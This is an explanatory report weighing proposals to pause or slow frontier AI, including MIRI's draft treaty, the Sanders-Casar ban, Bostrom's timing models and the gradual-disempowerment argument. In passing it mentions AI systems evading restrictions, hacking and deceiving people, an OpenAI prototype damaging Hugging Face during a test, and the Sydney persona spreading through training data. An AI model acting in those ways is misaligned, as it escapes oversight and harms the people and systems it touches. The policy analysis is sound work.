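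A 10% risk is a strong argument for action, but a weaker one for a halt that could last decades. On Carlsmith's figures, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Removing a 10% risk completely would then justify 10 to 100 years of delay, and halving it would justify 5 to 50. Someone who thinks each year of delay must lower the risk by a full percentage point would need to put the danger much higher than 10% before supporting a halt of several decades. MIRI's researchers do put it that high, but they concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

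### The terms of MIRI's draft treaty

The paper includes a draft treaty for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its 15 articles. The central limit is on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and monitors can pause it |
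| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

OpenAI used more than 10^25 operations, over ten times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A separate rule would prohibit using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. People could keep using current models that are safe, and an international technical body could authorise specialised training for uses such as medicine.

To enforce these limits, governments would track the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. At 40% of their top speed, they would need roughly five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could make little progress. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because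 a few companies dominate the supply chain.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits, as Carlsmith also warns. The paper cites a rate of improvement close to his. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take less than 10^24 in a little over two years and less than 10^22 in a little over six, when anyone could train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread across many sites. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so authorities could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Its researchers call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

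The treaty would also pressure countries outside it. Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort or in an emergency, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the paper, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals.

MIRI's researchers thought in November 2025 that these terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately. But they warned that once models could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Although coding is only part of research, a treaty signed now would probably need stricter terms than the draft.

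### A statement with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement on superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, has attracted far more support than MIRI's treaty. It calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In March, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cited the statement in support of a moratorium on new AI data centres.

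The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% does not measure support for a ban, because those who answered "not until it is safe" could favour either a ban or careful regulation. It also does not show whether people would accept restrictions on research or the threat of military strikes.

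### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

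The bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

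In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful about it. OpenAI did pause some of its frontier training later that month, but it decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

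The bill had not become law by early December. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. President Trump opposes international control of AI and describes its development as a race. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

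### Does the bill outlaw today's models?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, current models have two of the six traits, and the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. It could therefore force companies to withdraw existing models, including those that help find software flaws. People who broke the law recklessly but unintentionally could also face criminal penalties.

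The sponsors have publicly answered only part of this. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomes possible medical breakthroughs. Sanders thinks companies whose leaders admit to losing control should not be allowed to make their products more advanced. That is a reason to stop them from building the next model, but the ban on precursor traits goes further. The skinny bill might not be clearer, because Casar points to the full bill as a guide to how it would work, and the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

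Defining superintelligence is just as difficult. MIRI's paper defines it as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The bill requires only that a system beat people at most tasks. An earlier summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set an even lower bar, requiring only that a system match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A model might meet that definition years before it met MIRI's. Courts would also have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare a model with an average person or the best expert.

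Supporters of a ban can reply that a law doesn't need to define the danger exactly. Drink-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol instead of defining drunkenness. MIRI's treaty similarly sets a limit on training computation, which its technical body could change as methods improved. Companies would at least know in advance whether they were breaking the law. But the limit would stop some harmless models and might miss a dangerous one that needed little computation. On this point the treaty is better drafted than the bill, which relies on a list of traits.

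### Could a ban ever end?

Governments have lifted some restrictions on research quickly. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, the following February to discuss safety rules, and within two years of the call the US government had issued guidelines that let much of the work go ahead. By contrast, the ban on strep A vaccine trials that Grace cites lasted about three decades.

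Biologists could learn about the risks from small, contained experiments. MIRI doubts that researchers could learn enough about superintelligence in this way, so supporters of its treaty would need to agree on what other evidence would be good enough. The paper suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including:

- a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems;
- agreement among researchers that the methods would work on superintelligence;
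- strong controls on misuse;
- a single, globally monitored development project.

Someone would still have to judge whether developers had met these conditions. Under the treaty, fundamental changes would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place even after the other was satisfied. The October 2025 statement doesn't specify how many experts constitute a broad consensus. The Sanders and Casar ban is permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it.

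MIRI replies that governments should prepare for a long halt because they can shorten it if alignment turns out to be easy. Governments may be slower to give up powers than this assumes, but a ban could also end too soon. Scher and his colleagues admit that leaders who fear a secret project elsewhere might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

### Inspectors, prison terms and military strikes

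A ban would give governments power over chips, data centres and researchers. MIRI accepts that they could abuse this power and proposes narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. It points out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

MIRI also argues that letting the race continue would be worse for freedom, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This fits poorly with MIRI's main argument, since nobody would control a superintelligence that nobody could align. The point about freedom is a better reply to critics who think alignment is easy, because they have more reason to worry about who would end up in charge.

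The treaty would be hardest to enforce against its two founders, the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of its governing council, which decides unanimously, so either could probably block a finding against itself. Each would rely partly on its own intelligence agencies to detect cheating, and could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. Members might destroy a data centre in a small country without starting a wider war, but a strike on American or Chinese soil could lead to war between nuclear powers. In practice, the treaty would therefore depend on both governments continuing to believe that superintelligence threatened them too.

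## The case against slowing down: lost benefits and concentrated power

Even a treaty that worked exactly as MIRI intends would cause deaths if advanced AI could have cured diseases sooner. A milder slowdown would also cause deaths, though probably fewer. Opponents also object that somebody has to set the pace and would gain power over everyone else by doing so.

### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case that delay would mean more deaths. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure every disease and reverse ageing.

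Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone. Average remaining life is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much life people would gain. If they could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33%. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned readers not to take 97% as an acceptable risk, since the model leaves out so much.

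In a second model, people can also wait. Each year they wait, safety research lowers the risk from AI by a fixed percentage, but 2.5% of people die. The table shows how long Bostrom calculates they should wait to maximise average remaining life.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
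| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate or slow rate. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the wait for little added safety, and if it reduces the risk quickly, a long wait is unnecessary. The best launch date also differs from person to person, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

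Bostrom advises developing a sufficiently capable system quickly, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have such a system, because they can then test it directly. His advice conflicts with Amodei's call to slow down now, but not with preparing the tools for a later slowdown.

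### What one year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion. Suppose a one-year delay makes them all miss a cure. If every death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Lowering it by one point, for example from 10% to 9%, would save 83 million lives on average, 21 million more than the delay would lose.

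Other assumptions reduce the cut in risk that would justify the delay:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI would have given each of the 62 million ten more years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI would have prevented one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths, but extinction also prevents 1,000 years of births at today's rate | 0.04 points |

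Delaying drug discovery can do as much harm when approval is slow as when it is fast. If a cure takes eight years to reach patients, discovering it a year later still means another year of deaths. But if AI produces more drug candidates than regulators can process, as Amodei expects, some discoveries would have waited for review anyway. Researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown of frontier models.

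Bostrom's second model overstates the harm of waiting. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year because that fits an average of 40 remaining years, but most deaths come late in life, and the true figure today is 0.75%. A rate of 1% would allow for the ageing of people now alive. At that rate, the best wait under his formula is more than eight years instead of eight months if AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 5%, the best choice is still to launch now.

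### When future generations count

Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Average remaining life drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. The recommended wait is then at least four years in every case in Bostrom's original table.

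Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. He defends the narrower view, which considers only people now alive, as closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on living citizens than on people who may exist centuries from now. A critic replied that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. This example shows that people needn't value future generations as highly as themselves to want them to exist. Even a modest concern for future generations makes a delay of several years much easier to justify, if the delay lowers the risk.

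### Could faster growth be safer?

Some economists doubt that slower progress protects future generations. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology.

Faster progress can reduce state risk. Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year until it develops better protection. If that takes 50 years, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving until then. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the wait to 25 years and raises the chance to 78%. Stopping would be worst, because the danger would never end. Growth also makes societies richer, which may make them willing to give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological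 Risk* (2023) gives the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a possible example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect risk to rise at first and later fall. In their illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

With transition risk, the danger comes from each invention, so speed matters only if it makes inventions riskier. If 50 inventions each have a 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of survival is 61% at any speed. If haste raises the risk of each invention to 1.5%, the chance of survival falls to 47%. Misaligned superintelligence seems closer to this case, since most of the danger comes from building it, and developers in a hurry have less time to make it safe. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth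 is usually above zero and may be high. According to 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the paper also allows for faster growth raising transition risk, which happens if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger.

These models are therefore a better argument against halting all technology than against slowing frontier AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding or slowing all research. Their more optimistic results also depend on governments responding sensibly as dangers grow. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI in charge of the economy might underestimate the risks of growth if its values became fixed before anyone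 understood those risks.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the race between AI companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on market conditions. Regulation sometimes helps, and so does having fewer competitors. But leaving fewer companies in charge would concentrate power, which is what worries some opponents of a slowdown.

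### Who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture can happen even when a rule applies equally to everyone. Suppose a safety audit costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million, so requiring the audit could protect the larger company from competition. An agreement among the leading companies to improve their models more slowly might also work like a cartel, by letting them spend less on research without fear of losing customers to one another.

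David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science and technology advisers, suspects Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting this kind of protection. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, has also accused people who support pacing of seeking regulatory capture. In September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety. Bloomberg reported that Sacks replied that making products safe is a basic duty and companies should not demand a waiver in return. He called the industry a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI.

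The risk of capture depends on what the rule limits. A ceiling on how capable models may become would stop the leader first and let others catch up. A limit on how fast each company may improve would tend to preserve the existing order, which favors whoever is ahead. Anthropic could also profit from a rule that prevents a disaster, so Amodei's proposal can't be judged by his interests. Opponents have interests too: Jensen Huang, who plays down the dangers of AI, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg runs a company that develops frontier models and has rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

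### Spreading models to spread power

Microsoft organised the industry's main defence of open-weight models, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models would reduce competition and give a handful of companies control of a vital technology, and that one fault could then affect many users. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model for faults, but a closed one may fail in ways they can't detect. The signatories also defend distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers.

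Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but it asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States. A crackdown would make it harder for competitors to copy Claude, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in one as well as its stated concern about security.

The letter was a reply to possible restrictions on open-weight models rather than to pacing, and OpenAI eventually supported both the letter and the employees' July statement. The letter and the statement are compatible as long as a slowdown applies only to the most capable models. A stricter slowdown would also have to stop companies from publishing models above the limit. Publishing models makes users somewhat less dependent on the leading companies, but it also gives attackers the same models and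 does little to spread control over the data centres needed to train the next generation.

### The powers a moratorium needs

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which wants to automate work, objects to the state power that a moratorium would require. He expects that as AI spreads throughout the economy, governments would need extensive surveillance and coercion to hold it back, and controls much more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. He doubts that officials would use the extra time well. He also estimates that delaying medical breakthroughs by ten years could contribute to around a billion early deaths, although at today's death rate only about 620 million people would die in that time.

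Barnett also doesn't think that keeping humans in charge should take priority over everything else, since AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and human control might simply preserve existing biases and hierarchies. He would rather give AI systems legal rights and restrain anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence. People who agree with him have less reason to want a slowdown, even if it would keep humans in charge. Most supporters of pacing would answer that nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable AI system respect such an arrangement.

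Bostrom has similar worries about enforcement. A pause that exempted national security could move AI into military projects with less democratic oversight. A strong enforcement agency could push society towards totalitarianism, and a moratorium that governments promised to keep brief could become permanent. He finds a pause by the leading developer more attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

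One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that governments control nuclear material without running a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. This is a good answer for a slowdown that covers a handful of companies for a year or two, but a weaker one for a halt of several decades, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips as algorithms improved.

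A race concentrates power too. The duopoly that Sacks describes formed without a slowdown, and fast progress could give one company or government the lead it needs for an AI-enabled coup. The choice is therefore about who holds power. A government that enforces a limit may answer to courts and voters, whereas the founders of a winning company might answer to almost nobody. This difference favours a slowdown only where courts and elections still restrain the government and the limit also covers the government's own projects.

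### Karpf wants the public to set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agrees that the race is dangerous and thinks Amodei is sincere, but he disputes who should set its pace. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race, and that Anthropic could abandon them whenever they became inconvenient. He notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. By contrast, according to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

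Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that banks have them only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from investors in Anthropic. He fears a repeat of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to act as an independent check.

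Karpf makes a strong argument against relying on voluntary evaluation. Public regulation would give inspectors more authority, since a company could not dismiss them, but government agencies also struggle to match $400,000 salaries. The argument is not really a case against slowing down, because a public regulator could decide that frontier AI development should slow down.

### The Trump administration's position

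The Trump administration opposes an industry-wide slowdown. In September the president dismissed fears that runaway AI could threaten humanity and called the campaign for a slowdown politically motivated, Bloomberg reported. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He thinks companies should make their own products safe and slow down voluntarily if they need to. He also warns that a national slowdown would let China catch up.

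*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants to hold companies liable for harm instead of having officials approve each model. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agrees with him. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent.

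Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harm, but a weaker one to prevent a catastrophe they could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Liability would be unenforceable after human extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

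The administration itself held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which goes further than its stated position. Sacks supports standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors are truly independent of AI companies, which is close to the first step of Amodei's plan. He and Amodei disagree about the second step, a common limit agreed among companies with the government's help.

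## The view that deployment matters more than the speed of the frontier

Sacks would let companies choose their own speed and make them pay for the harm they cause. Some researchers think how fast frontier models improve is the wrong target, because AI affects people mainly through how they use it. One group expects society to adopt AI slowly enough for fairly ordinary safeguards to keep people in control. The other fears that people will gradually hand over control, even if AI never improves suddenly and every system does what its owner wants.

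### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the more hopeful view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers first invent methods, such as language models. Companies then build products with them, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. These later stages can be slow even when invention is fast.

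Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they clearly raised productivity. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Concerns about safety also slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it, when a warning would come too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems like this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

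They conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. They would put most controls where people use AI:

- give each system access only to the data and tools its task requires;
- audit it before and during use;
- install monitors that alert a person or stop the system when it behaves unexpectedly;
- make its actions reversible where possible;
- hold the companies that build and use it responsible for accidents.

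They don't want a person to approve every action. They think the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, as in the argument about unchecked work, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and safer browsers offer better protection.

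Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces, with some regulation, often reward safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They admit that this hasn't worked for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. AI that gives bad advice to millions of people may be more like social media than self-driving cars.

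The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for their view. They argued that a system has to succeed at less critical work before anyone gives it important powers, but OpenAI's prototype caused the damage during a test, before any customer had adopted it. However, their list includes two of the remedies for that attack, narrower permissions and better monitoring. Their forecast leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover the rapid use of Maven in Iran.

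### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because companies, governments and cultures can't function without human work and thought. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them because it has never gone away, but AI could remove it.

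Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Pay has stayed at around 60% of US output for more than a century. If AI does the same work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. Workers then lose income, and with it much of their influence over what companies produce, and strikes stop working. Companies and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon have, which makes AI more likely to replace workers.

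People might grow richer while this happens. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, total pay would still rise by two thirds. But spending from wages would influence a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

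Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Taxes on personal income and payrolls provide more than 80% of US federal revenue, so the government has a strong interest in an educated and productive population. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits, that interest would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which can often ignore their citizens. AI could also remove the need for willing police and soldiers, as in the coups that Davidson describes, and help a government stop protests before they grow. Elections could continue, but officials would risk less by ignoring voters.

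Norway offers some reassurance, since it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before AI profits arrive. Pensioners also have considerable political power, although most have stopped working. But both examples come from countries whose governments still need human workers, taxpayers and police, so they don't show what would happen if that need disappeared.

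According to the argument about culture, ideas and customs compete to spread. In the past they needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, and they can try out variations faster than people learn to resist them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an unstable character called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became part of the text that companies use to train new models, and a few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the example shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

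Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That could prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't solve the problem either, because an owner may have good reasons to replace people.

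The paper explains how people could gradually lose influence but doesn't estimate how likely this is or how fast it would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines several such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a weakness, because if consumers lost their incomes, many companies would lose sales and might cut the investment that pays for better AI. Progress would then continue only if AI-run businesses came to trade mainly with one another, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine, or if governments kept funding AI development.

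### Unnecessary for one side, insufficient for the other

A simple model with invented figures shows why both groups doubt that a slowdown would achieve much. Suppose today's AI could do 40% of a country's paid work, but organisations have handed over only 5%. Each year they hand over a tenth of the work that AI could do but people still do. Better AI systems raise the share AI could do by six percentage points a year. The table gives the share that AI ends up doing.

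| | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier at full speed | 12% | 49% |
| Frontier at half speed | 12% | 38% |
| Frontier stopped | 12% | 28% |
| Frontier at full speed, adoption at half the rate | 9% | 31% |

For the first two years, even stopping frontier development makes almost no difference, because organisations are still catching up with existing models. Over ten years, halving the adoption rate has nearly as much effect as stopping frontier development. Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude that a slowdown is unnecessary, because slow adoption already gives people time to add safeguards.

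Kulveit and colleagues have reason to call slowing the frontier insufficient. With the frontier at half speed, AI is doing 49% of the work only about three years later than at full speed, and companies and governments still have the same reasons to replace people. The delay would help if people used it to change those incentives or to learn how to recognise new forms of manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how much popular content it creates. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

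The speed of the frontier matters much more if organisations adopt AI quickly, so this view depends largely on whether adoption is slow. If organisations closed half of the remaining gap each year instead of a tenth, AI would be doing 88% of the work after ten years with the frontier advancing at full speed, but only 40% if the frontier had stopped.

### A billion users and 4% unemployment

More than a billion people now use AI, but that count doesn't measure how much work they give it. It includes both people who ask a chatbot for a recipe and engineers who let AI write nearly all of a program. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

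AI's ability to do paid work has improved quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

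Scores like these could change adoption suddenly. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result takes $100 of the client's time. If the AI fails, the client also pays the freelancer. At a 2.5% success rate, trying AI first costs $705 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $472. The break-even point is 20%, which the best models passed within about a year. A client who can't judge the work would gain less, since most of the AI's attempts still fall short.

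AI has had little effect on the US labour market as a whole. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and employment had fallen by 6,000. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, while data centre construction has added an estimated 319,000 jobs above its previous trend.

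So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about jobs. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing any layoffs. The labour market will also react late if organisations need time to rearrange their work. Adoption has been fast inside AI companies; Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and denies that controls can make up for a lack of alignment.

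Low unemployment does not answer Kulveit and colleagues either, because a manager can keep a job while approving whatever an AI system recommends. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked with Anthropic on a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examines how AI can undermine people's own judgement about beliefs, values and actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the potential for such harm seemed to be increasing. This is evidence about individual users rather than economies or governments. In October, a researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

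### Where slow adoption offers no protection

Kapoor and Narayanan have since made clear that slow adoption doesn't protect people from attackers. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they note that a criminal can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Protection then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

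Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outside experts who find flaws. In biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to get around these defences. They concede that a government can find it easier to restrict AI companies than to build resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies.

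They think restricting access to dangerous capabilities gains at most a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. They still see some value in that time, and accept that testing models before release could let defenders prepare. Six months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They don't think preserving existing institutions should be a goal in itself. Their new research organisation, STABL, will study both how quickly AI is improving and how institutions can adapt to it.

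In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless the pattern breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about whether such a break is already under way.

### Twenty-three measures worth taking either way

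The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours technological innovation, examined the case for pacing in August 2026. It found serious uncertainty about how much automating AI research will speed up progress, but thought the possible harm justified preparation. It also feared that an unprepared government would react to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

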